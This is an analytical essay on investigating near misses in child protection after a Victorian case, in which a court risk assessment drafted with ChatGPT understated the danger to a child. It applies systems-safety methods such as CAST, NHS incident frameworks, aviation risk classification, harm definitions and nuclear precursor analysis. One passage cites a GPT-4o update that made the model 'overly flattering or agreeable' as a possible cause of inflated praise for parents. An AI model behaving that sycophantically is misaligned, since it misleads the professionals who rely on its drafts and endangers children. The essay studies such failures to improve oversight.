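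When staff were asked why senior managers heard so little, they mostly talked about blame. A service manager had told one team leader "you need to cover yourself" after finding that a decision was missing from the file. A specialist worker thought that colleagues did not want others to know which cases they were working on, in case they got one wrong. Several staff doubted that senior managers wanted to hear about near misses. Frontline managers disagreed, insisting that they wanted open discussion and worried more about staff covering things up. Some senior managers questioned whether they needed to know. There was no reporting system, and a service manager said that staff had no way "to put our hands up" about a close call.

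The 60 examples don't show how often near misses happen, because the researchers asked for examples and mostly got ones about someone preventing harm, which are the easiest for staff to talk about. More seriously, Bostock and colleagues admit that because they interviewed mainly frontline staff and families, they identified active failures well but latent failures poorly. They were "in danger of echoing the bias of traditional inquiries", which had expected improvement to come from frontline workers and junior managers.

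They could only suggest where latent failures might lie. One possibility was the pressure to complete assessments on time, which may have left workers less time to talk to parents and children, and therefore less chance to check what they had written. The policy-makers who set such deadlines meant to keep children safe. A worker who uses ChatGPT to save time may be responding to the same pressure, but investigators can't find that out by examining only the worker.

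### Analysing the Victorian report with CAST

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is designed to help investigators look beyond the front line. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson invented it and set out the underlying theory in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. In this theory, accidents are failures of control. People at each level of an organisation control the work below them through rules, training, approvals and equipment. To do this well, they need feedback that gives them an accurate picture of what is going on. An accident can therefore happen even when everyone follows the rules, if missing feedback has left people with the wrong picture.

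Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about causes are no longer complete because computers and people's roles have changed. The consequence for investigators, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that human error is "a symptom, not a cause".

An analyst using CAST first identifies the hazard and the safety rules that should have prevented it. The analyst then describes who was supposed to enforce those rules, examines each of those enforcers, and finally looks for weaknesses across the whole organisation. CAST has mostly been used in industries such as aviation and chemicals. What follows is an illustration based on published evidence, not a full analysis.

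In the Victorian case the hazard was that the court had in front of it a risk assessment that understated the danger to the child and that looked like a professional's considered judgement. This lasted for about a week before the lawyer noticed. Whether it led to harm depended partly on what the court happened to decide in that time. An analyst might write four safety rules:

- Every risk assessment that goes to court must be the judgement of a practitioner who has weighed all the important facts in the file.
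- Someone other than the author must be able to spot an assessment that contradicts those facts before it goes to court.
- If anyone finds a serious fault later, the department must be able to correct the report before the court relies on it.
- Case information must stay in systems that the department controls.

As far as anyone knows, only the third of the four rules was followed. The table lists who had some control over the outcome. It relies on OVIC's account, except for the duties of the lawyer and OpenAI, which are an analyst's reading of their roles. The word "perhaps" marks conjecture.

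| Who | Responsibility | Information they had | Feedback they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Assess the risk and write the report | The facts about the doll; no specific rule on AI tools | A warning that the draft contradicted itself; perhaps any criticism of earlier AI drafts |
| Team manager | Review the report and sign it off | The full text; perhaps the May 2023 sessions on AI risks | Perhaps any notice that ChatGPT had drafted it |
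| Lawyer | Put reliable evidence before the court | The report, on the day of the hearing | Notice of how the worker had drafted it; perhaps a chance to read it before filing |
| IT staff | Control which websites staff can open | Logs of visits to ChatGPT, which they analysed only after the incident | What staff typed and what they did with the replies |
| Senior leaders | Set rules, train staff and check that safeguards work | The general risks of AI tools | How staff were using the tools; perhaps whether managers had passed on the warnings |
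| OpenAI | Warn users of the tool's limits | The prompts and replies | The case file, and what the worker did with the text |

OVIC explains much less about why these people acted as they did. The best evidence is about the worker, who wanted to save time. The worker openly demonstrated ChatGPT to colleagues, which suggests that the worker did not think using it broke a serious rule. If nobody had objected to the two other court reports the worker wrote with ChatGPT, the worker also had some reason to believe the method was safe.

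The record shows only that the manager reviewed the report and signed it. The senior staff who later examined the unit's files already had concerns about how thorough its risk assessments were, so a thin assessment may not have stood out. The manager may have checked only that each section was complete, and the section on strengths did list strengths. Or they may have skimmed a long document shortly before it was due. A better template would help in the first case and a lighter workload in the second, but OVIC does not describe how the manager carried out the review.

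The lawyer may simply have been preparing for the hearing. Someone who reads court reports from many teams would be well placed to notice strange language, which is one of the two things the lawyer reported. OVIC does not explain whether lawyers normally saw reports before they were filed. If they didn't, the lawyer's check came late because the department had not planned one before filing.

The IT staff could have blocked ChatGPT but had no obvious reason to single it out, since many employees may have been using it for harmless tasks such as translation. Senior leaders had a better reason to act, because they knew enough about the risks to arrange sessions for managers. The department explained that it asked managers to brief their own teams so that each manager could relate the subject to the team's work. This approach probably also cost little. ChatGPT had been public for about six months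 at the time, and leaders may have assumed that the general technology policy would cover the rest. OVIC mentions no check on whether the briefings took place.

OpenAI offered a general writing tool and could hardly have foreseen the worker's report. By the time of OVIC's investigation, ChatGPT's home screen displayed a warning that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. That warning applied equally to everything ChatGPT wrote, so it could not have directed the worker to the sentence about toys.

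Together, these accounts show that colleagues, managers and IT staff each had some of the relevant information, which an inquiry into any one person would miss. OVIC describes nothing that would have brought that information together before the report reached court.

CAST also involves looking for changes over time, because a safeguard can weaken even when its procedure stays the same. Once ChatGPT could turn rough notes into finished prose, the manager had one fewer warning sign to look for during review, and OVIC does not mention any change to the review in response.

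### The records an investigator would need

Nearly all the uncertainty in this analysis comes from records that the investigators lacked or did not publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to examine harm or near misses caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It groups the possible causes into system factors, such as how developers trained and configured the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the information available; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To distinguish them, investigators need logs of what the system received and did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Public databases usually lack such records because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

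In the doll passage, the cause was contextual if the worker never told ChatGPT how the father had used the doll, and cognitive if ChatGPT had that information and misinterpreted it. A system factor is also possible. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable". The update came long after the Victorian report, but a similar tendency might help explain the inflated praise of parents that reviewers found in the unit's files. To test this, an investigator would need to know which version the worker had used and rerun the same prompts on it.

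The department may have been able to get the prompts from the worker, who could open the ChatGPT account when the department could not. OVIC does not record whether anyone asked the worker for them. By then the worker was facing questions about a breach of policy and had an obvious reason to refuse.

Drafts and an edit history would show how much of ChatGPT's text the worker changed, how long they spent on it and whether the manager's review led to any corrections. OVIC's list of the documents it analysed includes extracts from court reports, audit logs, management briefs and correspondence, but no drafts. OVIC also gives no figures for the unit's caseloads, vacancies or deadlines, even though the worker gave saving time as a reason for using ChatGPT. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the worker was overloaded or just impatient.

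The most important gap is that OVIC lists no interviews with the worker, the manager who approved the report, or the lawyer who questioned it. The manager and the lawyer knew the most about how one check failed and another succeeded. OVIC could decide whether the department had breached privacy law without interviewing them, but a systems inquiry would need their accounts.

A public body can collect some of this evidence in advance by giving staff an approved tool that stores prompts alongside the case file, and by saving each version of a court report. But these records create another store of very sensitive information and let managers watch their staff more closely. Allowing only investigators to see the records, and deleting them once the court case is over, would reduce both problems.

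### What such an inquiry would recommend

OVIC's main remedy was a ban. Few measures are better at keeping case information inside the department, because blocking a website protects every file without relying on anyone's judgement, and the block can start within weeks. An investigator using CAST might well recommend a ban as a temporary measure, at least until the department could see what its staff were typing.

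The recommendations would differ most on the quality of the assessment, where a ban removes one source of error but leaves the checks as they were. A systems inquiry would probably propose changes such as these:

- The worker states on the draft whether an AI tool wrote any of it, so that the manager knows to read it differently.
- The manager compares the list of strengths with the list of concerns, and asks about any person or object that appears in both.
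- A lawyer reads the report before it goes to court.
- Staff can ask about a new tool, or report a colleague's use of it, without starting a disciplinary case.
- Someone responsible for professional practice sees the logs of AI use along with a sample of the documents that staff produced.

The comparison of strengths and concerns would have exposed the contradiction about the doll, whether a person or an AI had written it. It would also work on the weak assessments that staff wrote unaided. But it depends on people doing it properly every time, and the manager's existing review had just failed for reasons that nobody has established. If that manager had too many reports to read, an extra comparison would become another formality.

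For this reason, the best recommendations would reduce the work staff have to do. The worker had used ChatGPT partly to turn dot points into full paragraphs, although the department's writing guide asked for a clear and concise style. If the court would accept dot points in some sections, the department could tell staff to leave them as they are. Workers would then have less reason to use a chatbot, and managers could again see where the analysis was thin. A ban would leave staff with the same writing to do, and some may use chatbots on their own phones, which the department's logs don't cover.

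These proposals are guesses until someone interviews the people concerned. They also take longer than a ban and are harder to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a website is blocked much more easily than whether managers are reading carefully. A department facing both dangers at once would have good reason to block the tools first and then investigate why its review failed.

### Individual responsibility

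Critics object that if an investigator tries to show why every action made sense, nobody will be held responsible. The worker submitted a machine's assessment of a child to a court, and the manager signed it. Talking about feedback and workloads can sound like an excuse.

Explaining an action does not justify it. A CAST analysis of the Victorian case would still record that the worker left an obvious contradiction in the report and that the manager approved it. It would also identify the conditions that made both failures more likely. If the analysis showed that the worker had never read the draft, or had lied about the prompts, the employer could still act on that.

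The English system deals with the problem by separating the tasks. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, a criminal investigation, a coroner's inquiry or a professional body's disciplinary process may run alongside a practice review, and people are promised freedom from blame only for what they did in good faith. The inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old whom several London agencies failed to protect, similarly called for "not a blame-free culture, but a learning culture", in which individual responsibility "had to be recognised" (quoted by Bostock and colleagues).

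Keeping the review separate from the disciplinary process is harder than it sounds, because both need the same witness. A worker who expects a disciplinary hearing has good reason to tell the reviewer as little as possible, and a reviewer who hears an admission of recklessness can't easily ignore it. Before the first interview, the people running the review need to decide who will see the notes and what reviewers would have to pass on. Otherwise the reviewer may promise workers that they can speak candidly and then be unable to keep that promise.

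The objection is stronger against investigators who apply the approach selectively. They may sympathise with an overworked social worker but condemn the executives who failed to provide training, even though executives also act under pressure and on incomplete information. The decision to brief only managers in May 2023, for example, may have looked sensible at the time. Investigators who don't ask why senior managers acted as they did only move the blame upwards. They have to apply the same standard at every level, and consider at each whether someone knew of the danger and ignored it.

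An inquiry on this scale would need interviews with at least five groups of people, a reconstruction of the drafting and a good deal of expert time, all for a report that was replaced by the department before it affected any decision. The blog Entropic Thoughts, summarising Leveson's handbook on CAST, accepts that deeper analysis means analysing fewer accidents, but says investigators can still learn more.

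## The case for investigating only some near misses in depth

Staff who draft with AI correct its mistakes every day. They fix a date, restore a missing "not" or delete praise for a parent when nothing in the file supports it. Many of these mistakes could have led to serious harm in other circumstances, so a broad definition of a near miss covers more of them than anyone could study.

The Victorian unit's cases show roughly how much staff time in-depth investigations could take. Reviewers found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of the unit's 796 cases. If 20 of those 100 files had contained a serious error that someone caught, and each inquiry had needed five interviews, investigators would have held 100 interviews about one unit's work in one year. Most would have been with the workers and managers who were also needed to visit families and check the next report.

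Good reviewers are also scarce. *Learning for the future* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the quality of a child safeguarding review depends above all on the reviewer's skill and knowledge, and that local agencies often struggle to recruit suitable people. A public body that tries to investigate every near miss in depth will have to give much of the work to less skilled reviewers, whose reports may describe what happened without explaining why.

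### Whether reviews change practice

Investigating every near miss would be easier to justify if reviews reliably made work safer. The longest record comes from England's serious case reviews, with nine national analyses covering more than 1,700 cases. *Pathways to harm, pathways to protection* (Sidebotham, Brandon and colleagues, 2016) covers 293 reviews of incidents from 2011 to 2014. Dickens and colleagues wrote the last of the nine, on 235 cases from April 2017 to September 2019. They had the reports for 166 of these cases and studied 49 in depth.

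Their main lessons were that practitioners should distinguish neglect from the effects of poverty, communicate well with families and each other, and notice children's behaviour as well as what they say. Dickens and colleagues admitted that none of this was new. That is partly because they chose to look closely at neglect, professional practice and the voice of the child, on the grounds that those problems had come up throughout the history of the reviews. This made them less likely to find unfamiliar problems.

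Sidebotham and colleagues found no change in the number of children's deaths linked directly to maltreatment and, if anything, a fall in death rates for all but older adolescents. Child protection activity was increasing every year at the time, so these trends don't show whether the reviews worked.

In early 2022, Dickens and colleagues asked almost a hundred safeguarding professionals what the reviews had changed in their areas. Some described specific results. One review about young parents led to condom distribution, a specialist health visitor for pregnant teenagers and work with young fathers. After another review, agencies trained hotel staff and taxi drivers to recognise sexual exploitation. Other professionals saw little impact, and one compared the recurring messages to "Groundhog day". These accounts are good evidence that a review can change local services, but they don't show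 how often that happens or whether children became safer.

The same lessons may keep recurring because the reviews are poor. *Re-envisaging professional curiosity and challenge* (Dickens, Cook and colleagues, 2023) found that reviewers often blamed a lack of "professional curiosity", meaning a readiness to question what families and colleagues say, without examining why it was lacking. In one case, the mother of a severely disabled boy did not speak English well and appeared only once in the records the reviewer saw. The reviewer wrote that practitioners had needed a little more curiosity, but did not explore why they had lacked it or whether interpreters were available.

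The same lessons may also recur because the work is hard. In another of these cases, a midwife had to make eight visits in a day, with 15 minutes for each, and advice to be more curious would not have given her more time. Social workers have to trust parents enough to work with them, yet stay alert to deceit. They can't remove every child who might be at risk, and more than 66,000 children became subject to child protection plans in 2018–19. Even excellent reviews would keep finding misjudgements under those conditions.

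Nobody knows how much each explanation contributes, because the review reports don't record what agencies did afterwards. Dickens and colleagues called for a long-term study to follow reviews from commissioning to the response. Health research has a similar gap. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a 2026 study of mental health care, notes that little research has linked investigations to improvements that reduce harm. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of health staff in Australia and other countries, states that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm.

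Both explanations are reasons to be selective. If reviews are shallow, a public body should hold fewer and give each one enough time to find out why the error happened. If the work is hard for reasons everyone already knows, the money for reviews would do more good spent on smaller caseloads or better software. But someone still has to investigate each type of error thoroughly the first time to find out whether the reasons for it are already known.

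Selecting fewer cases does not by itself produce better reviews. England's newer safeguarding practice reviews were meant to be more selective and analytical, but most of those that Dickens and colleagues read still resembled the old kind. Agencies had started 372 reviews by the end of 2021, but the researchers could obtain only 117 completed ones, partly because of the pandemic and because some reviews had only recently started. According to Research in Practice's *'Radical' shift needed in child safeguarding reviews* (2025), the national panel that oversees the system later reported that local agencies still varied notably in their capacity and capabilities.

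### A fixed list of errors

The simplest way to select cases would be to list in advance the errors that always need a full inquiry. Hospitals have a list of "never events", preventable incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Isham, Taylor and Scott (2021), in *Feasibility and acceptability of the 'Never Events' method*, explored whether child protection in the UK could use a similar list.

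The researchers surveyed 46 practitioners, most commonly from health and social work. Asked whether a list might be useful, 37 answered "yes" or "maybe", one answered "no" and eight did not answer. Only ten took part in a second survey, which asked them to rank seven categories of possible never events. A panel of senior practitioners then discussed the results. Because the researchers counted "yes" and "maybe" together, the 37 answers are evidence of interest in the idea but not of support.

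The panel found it harder to agree on what belonged on the list. Anyone can see that operating on the wrong knee is an error, but abuse is often hidden, so child protection workers have to judge from partial signs. They disagreed about which harms anyone could have prevented. One participant feared that a list would simply make it easier to blame social workers. The panel also questioned how agencies with different management structures, and sometimes little trust in each other, could share responsibility for an event. Isham and colleagues concluded that practitioners were unlikely to endorse the model.

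A short list might still work for AI errors that anyone can recognise, such as a citation to a judgment that doesn't exist or a chatbot's remarks left in a court report. It would be much less useful for a misjudged risk assessment, which is more likely to endanger a child.

### How the NHS decides what to investigate

NHS trusts run hospitals and other services in England. Under a 2010 policy, they chose which incidents to investigate mainly by how harmful the outcome was, as *Closing investigations* describes. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) has replaced that policy, and all trusts have had to follow it since autumn 2023. Couto and Welch (2026) report in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* that PSIRF also covers near misses.

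The method is set out in NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022), which the organisation revised in September 2025. A trust first works out how many incidents its trained staff have time to examine. It then goes through incident records, complaints and past investigations with clinicians, patients' representatives and others, and agrees on its main safety problems and which of them it is already trying to fix. The result is a plan for the next 12 to 18 months, which applies three broad rules:

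- If staff don't understand the causes well and little improvement work is under way, they examine the incident.
- If earlier investigations have explained the causes, and the trust is acting on them and monitoring the results, it concentrates on that work and may simply record the new incident.
- If staff can't tell whether an incident needs a closer look, they first assess the case records.

Under these rules, a hospital might closely examine the first invented diagnosis from a note-taking tool but only record the thirtieth while it fixes the tool.

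Staff can examine an incident without a full investigation, which can take up to six months. They can hold a "swarm huddle", in which they gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened. They can also hold an after action review, a structured discussion of what they expected, what happened, why the two differed and what they can learn.

Severity still matters in some cases. If a death was more likely than not due to problems in care, the trust must investigate it fully. Never events used to require a full investigation too, but NHS England now lets trusts choose a proportionate response while it reviews the list of never events. Even when a trust only records an incident, it must involve the people affected and carefully consider any request from them for a closer look.

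Recent evaluations suggest that staff like this approach but find it hard to apply. In October 2025, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety nationally, published *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. HSSIB found that staff welcomed the move away from blame, and that many incidents that would once have led to an investigation now lead to an after action review. But some employers gave so little support that staff attended training in their own time, and investigators who were short of time relied on written statements when they should have interviewed people.

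HSSIB also suggested that NHS England provide practical steps for choosing a response. In its reply, NHS England described work on training, oversight, coroners' inquests and the set of investigation tools, but did not mention any new guidance on that choice.

GP practices have had similar trouble. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) covers the second year of a pilot with about 16 teams. It draws on 36 survey responses, and on interviews and focus groups with 30 staff. The teams made good progress in recording incidents but struggled to define a "proportionate" response. Most participants described the change as "difficult" or "neutral". The network both ran and evaluated the pilot, and the teams were volunteers, so other practices might find the change even harder.

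Neither evaluation measured whether patients became safer. The charity Patient Safety Learning has asked NHS England and the health department to commission a full evaluation.

### A selection rule for AI errors

A public body that wants to investigate only some AI errors in depth needs a more definite test than "proportionate" for choosing them. Airlines use one called event risk classification, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, describes in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). After an event, safety staff ask what the most credible outcome would have been if it had escalated into an accident, which is often less extreme than the worst outcome imaginable. They also ask how effective the remaining safeguards were at preventing that accident.

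The two answers determine a cell in a four-by-four grid. The grid has 13 possible scores, from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500, and three colour bands from green to red. An airline can use the score to decide whether to investigate. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* describes the European Union's similar official scheme for aviation, which combines the severity of the potential accident with its probability.

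A social work department could use these questions but should ignore the scores. ICAO notes that the method was not designed for other industries, has not been reviewed since 2010, and uses a linear model of accidents that conflicts with systems thinking. The method also rates each event separately, without considering how many other people could make the same mistake. This is a serious gap for AI because hundreds of staff may use the same tool for the same task.

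A rule for AI near misses could combine the airline questions with the NHS question about what people already understand:

1. Correct the document, check whether the same error affects other current cases, and record what happened. Do this for every near miss.
2. Suppose that nobody had caught the error. Decide whether the most credible outcome would have been trivial, serious but reversible, or serious and lasting.
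3. Identify the safeguards that remained after the catch, and judge whether they would have prevented that outcome. Don't count any that had already missed the error.
4. Estimate how many other people use the same workflow, meaning the same kind of tool for the same kind of document, with the same checks.
5. Find out whether anyone already understands the cause and is fixing it.
6. Choose between a record, a short review and a full inquiry.

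A full inquiry is justified when the error could credibly have caused serious, lasting harm, the remaining safeguards were weak and nobody understands the cause. Other serious errors need only a short review, such as an after action review. If the outcome would have been trivial, a record is enough. When many people use the workflow, the response moves up one level. When someone understands the cause and is already fixing it, the organisation records the error and concentrates on the fix. If the same kind of error happens after the fix is complete, the organisation probably misunderstood the cause and should investigate again.

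The table applies the rule to three errors. It assumes that a colleague spotted the misspelt name and the invented citation before the documents went out.

| | Misspelt name in a letter | Invented citation in a legal argument | Victorian court report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible outcome | Trivial: annoyance and a corrected letter | Serious but reversible: wasted court time or a ruling that needs an appeal | Serious and lasting: a child returned to danger |
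| Remaining safeguards | Strong: the recipient would notice | Usually strong: the other side and the judge can look it up | Weak: whatever the court or the other parties noticed |
| Others using the workflow | Perhaps many | Perhaps many | Unknown, but 100 of the unit's cases showed signs of ChatGPT |
| Cause understood and fix under way | Yes, if staff are correcting the tool's list of names | Yes, if the office now checks every citation | No, when the lawyer raised it |
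| Response | Record | Record | Full inquiry |

The answers would change with the circumstances. If a council's lawyer cited an invented judgment against a parent who had no lawyer, the parent would be much less likely to find the error, and the judge might be the only safeguard left. A short review would be sensible even if the office had begun checking citations. Recording the error doesn't excuse the lawyer who submitted it. The rule determines how much effort goes into learning from the error, and an employer or regulator can deal with misconduct separately.

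In the Victorian case, the court still had to decide the long-term arrangement, so it could credibly have returned the child without enough protection. The rule would not have required a full inquiry into every other file in which reviewers saw signs of ChatGPT. The department's reviewers judged those files less dangerous, so a joint review would probably have been enough.

Someone outside the team should apply the rule, because the manager who approved a document has a reason to rate the remaining safeguards as strong.

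### Early warnings that look trivial

The strongest objection comes from people who would investigate the whole system. They argue that screening requires information that only an investigation can provide. Whoever screens a near miss has to judge the other safeguards without having examined them, and may trust any that haven't yet visibly failed. Before the Victorian error, for example, most people would have called the manager's sign-off an effective safeguard.

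An error that looks trivial may also be the first sign of something dangerous. If a transcription tool regularly misspells unusual names, staff who search the case database may miss earlier warnings about the same person. In the study by Bostock and colleagues, such a warning led a social worker to discover a man's conviction for rape. A misspelt name does little damage in a letter, but in that warning it could have kept her from finding out about him. Dickens and colleagues similarly observe that, among families, the worst cases rarely stand out except in hindsight.

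An organisation can reduce this risk by investigating a few low-rated near misses picked at random. If these keep revealing serious weaknesses, the screening is too lax. A small sample will still miss rare dangers. If one in 200 low-rated near misses conceals a serious weakness and investigators examine two a month, they have only about a one-in-nine chance of finding such a case within a year. Random checks are better for testing the screening than for finding a particular hidden fault.

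Grouping small errors by tool and type of document would reveal some of the faults that random checks miss. The NHS guidance allows trusts to investigate a cluster of incidents together, and airlines can add up the scores of many small events to see whether risk is rising. Grouping works only if there are enough reports. The Health Innovation Network found that individual GP practices had too few incidents to spot trends easily, and a small social work team would have the same problem unless it combined its records with other teams'.

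Staff also need a way to ask for a closer look when something seems odd, even if the rule doesn't require one. NHS England tells trusts to consider a response to any incident that reveals an unexpected level of risk, even if their plan doesn't cover it.

All this screening assumes that the error was a near miss. The Victorian report was before the court for about a week, and a department that files such a case under "no harm" needs a way to know that nothing happened to the child or the family as a result.

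## How to test the claim that no harm resulted

OVIC concluded that the faults in the Victorian court report did not ultimately "change the decision making" of Child Protection or the court. It gave no reasons and did not list the decisions it considered. The finding is still plausible. The worker had written the report to support Child Protection's concerns about the child, so a reader who missed the contradiction about the doll would still have found arguments for protection. The court also later received a replacement report.

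"No changed decision" is a narrower claim than "no harm", and it is easy to apply beyond the evidence. In her reply, the department's secretary, Peta McCannon, cited OVIC's report as confirming that no decisions had changed in the unit's other cases either. But OVIC had reported only that the department's reviewers considered those cases less dangerous, which doesn't rule out smaller effects. OVIC published nothing about the decisions made in those cases.

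### Harm compared with what

Counterfactual harm is how much worse off someone is than they would have been had a stated event not happened. If U is how well someone actually fares and U* is how well they would have fared without the event, the harm is U* − U when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, formalizes this by comparing an action with a default action. Gains count as zero, so the time a chatbot saves on 99 reports does not offset the harm to a child from the hundredth.

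The definition can be applied only after someone has specified the event and the person. If the event is the misjudgement about the doll and the person is the child, there may well have been no harm. If the event is the worker's decision to use ChatGPT, the child's parents and carer also need to be considered, because their information went to OpenAI.

People who say that an error did no harm may have any of three comparisons in mind, and each needs different evidence.

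| Comparison | What an investigator needs to know | Answer in the Victorian case |
|---|---|---|
| The same case without the AI error | What Child Protection and the court would have decided with a sound report from the start | The same, according to OVIC |
| The same error, but uncaught | Whether anyone else would have noticed it, and what the court would have ordered if nobody had | Unknown |
| The same workflow across many cases | How often it produces serious errors, and how often those lead to wrong decisions | Unknown |

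OVIC's finding is about what would have happened in this case without the error, which is what the family most needs to know. But the outcome of one family's case is very little help to a department deciding whether to let its staff keep drafting with AI, because the department needs to know about the workflow.

Even the narrow claim takes work to test. An investigator could list every decision made while the flawed report was in circulation, including minor ones such as how often the parents could visit, and find out who had read the report before each one. It is harder to establish what those people would have decided with a sound report. The investigator could give the flawed report to several experienced practitioners and the replacement to several others, without telling either group what happened, and compare the orders they recommend. If the groups agreed, that would be fair evidence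 that the error made no difference. But a small test could miss a modest effect, and practitioners who know they are in a study may read more carefully than people preparing for a hearing.

### When another cause would have done the same

The simple comparison fails when another cause would have led to the same harm. Suppose a worker files an AI-drafted report that understates a danger, the court sends the child home, and the child is hurt. If the worker had written a careful report instead, it would have missed the deadline, and the court would have relied on an older report with the same mistake. Because the child would have been hurt either way, the AI-drafted report did no harm by the simple definition, even though the court relied on it.

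Philosophers call this pre-emption: one cause produces the result and, by doing so, stops another from producing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to deal with such cases by asking what caused an outcome and whether that outcome was worse than a default level of well-being. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), sets out three conditions for saying that one event, rather than a stated alternative, caused one outcome rather than another:

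1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts that, if they stay as they really were while the alternative replaces the event, leave a different outcome.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

The second condition deals with back-ups. In the example, the court did not rely on the older report. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and replaces the AI-drafted report with a careful but late one, the court has nothing that makes the home look safe, and the child stays in care. The AI-drafted report therefore counts as a cause of the injury.

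Richens and colleagues reply that this method finds harm where there was none. In their example, an officer can rescue a drowning soldier. One gunman will shoot the soldier only if the officer does nothing, and a second will shoot him only if the officer rescues him. The officer does nothing and the soldier dies. If the analyst holds fixed that the second gunman did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer seems to have harmed him. *Counterfactual harm* puts the harm the officer caused at zero, because the soldier would have died anyway.

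They also distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, Bob is worse off than he might have been, but it seems more natural to say that she failed to benefit him. A manager who signs a report without reading it could similarly claim only to have failed to remove someone else's error. That defence is weak because checking the report was the manager's job. The default in such a case should be what the person had a duty to do, so an investigator has to establish that duty before calculating any harm.

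In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), which Beckers and colleagues cite, the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that no definition of harm handles all the examples and that philosophers should stop relying on the concept. An inquiry can follow much of his advice by reporting what happened to each person, what would probably have happened otherwise, and which back-up causes or safeguards were in place, without deciding whether this amounts to "harm". If a law or policy uses the word, the inquiry may still have to choose a definition, and it should then state which one it used.

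Pre-emption also complicates the claim that catching an error saved someone. If the Victorian lawyer had missed the doll passage, the judge or someone representing the child might have noticed it later. The parents' lawyers would have had little reason to point it out, because it made their clients look better. Nobody knows whether the lawyer prevented a dangerous decision or only corrected the report earlier than someone else would have.

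### The child, the parents and the carer

The interim orders would probably have kept the child out of the home during the week the flawed report was before the court, whatever the report contained. The child's safety that week is therefore good evidence that the orders worked, but almost no evidence that the report was harmless, because the danger was in how it could have influenced the long-term order.

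The distress of the parents and the carer had nothing to do with any court decision. It came from the worker's disclosure of their information to OpenAI, even though they felt it only because the department told them. If the department had said nothing, they would not have been distressed, but they also could not have asked what had happened to their information.

Other effects are harder to trace. OVIC does not record whether replacing the report delayed the final order and kept the child and parents waiting. It inferred from the nine other examples it read that staff had probably sent OpenAI large amounts of highly sensitive information about other families. It does not mention whether those families learned of this or how they were affected. An inquiry limited to changed decisions would miss all of these effects.

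### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Reactor cores are so rarely damaged that a year without an accident reveals little about how safe the plants were. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies precursors, events that could have become accidents if more had gone wrong. The agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that NRC analysts review the plants' operating experience and rank events by the calculated probability of core damage.

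The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The first major report appeared in 1982 and covered events from 1969 to 1979. Its main purpose was to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a period, rather than grade individual plants. A department examining an AI workflow has a similar aim, because it wants to know about every report that staff draft that way.

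Analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with an event and branches into success and failure at each later safeguard. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes how they treat a reported event as part of an imagined accident that further failures could complete. They count whatever failed as a failure and assign whatever worked the probability it had of failing, so a safeguard that happened to work this time does not make the event look harmless.

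After an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of grid power, NRC analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Either kind of incident counts as a precursor if the calculated figure is at least one in a million.

The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if the probability of core damage was at least one in a thousand. In a report covering a decade, the NRC counted 138 precursors and said it had last identified a significant one in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Counting accidents would not have revealed any of these precursors. The NRC also uses the results to assess whether its safety programmes are working.

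Both measures have counterparts in social work. A misjudged report that a manager has signed is like an event that could start an accident. A team that drafts with a chatbot for months without its managers knowing is like a plant with faulty equipment, even if no serious error has appeared yet. The comparison is weaker on data, because nuclear analysts have long records of how often pumps and generators fail, while a child protection department has probably never counted how often its lawyers miss a contradiction.

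### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. It starts after the manager has signed off a report containing an error as serious as the one about the doll. The probability that the department's lawyer misses the error is 0.82. If the lawyer misses it, the probability that the court and the other parties miss it too is 0.5. If nobody catches it, the probability that it leads to a wrong decision is 0.1, which is low because a court hears other evidence and may reach the right decision anyway.

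The risk of a wrong decision is 0.82 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.041, or about 41 in every 1,000 such reports.

| Stage | Invented probability | Reports remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has signed a report with a serious error | Already happened | 1,000 |
| The lawyer misses the error | 0.82 | 820 |
| The court and the other parties miss it | 0.5 | 410 |
| The court makes a wrong decision because of it | 0.1 | 41 |

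That is about four wrong decisions for every 100 seriously flawed reports. Most people would consider this far too many if each decision could return a child to danger. Yet an investigator who picked one of the flawed reports at random would almost certainly find that it had not led to a wrong decision.

An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing from one harmless case about whether the workflow is safe. If the investigator starts out thinking that a risk of 4.1 per cent and a risk of a tenth of that are equally likely, one harmless case raises the probability of the lower risk from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. To rule out a risk of 4.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 72 seriously flawed reports in a row would have to reach the department's lawyers without leading to a wrong decision, and no responsible department would wait for that many.

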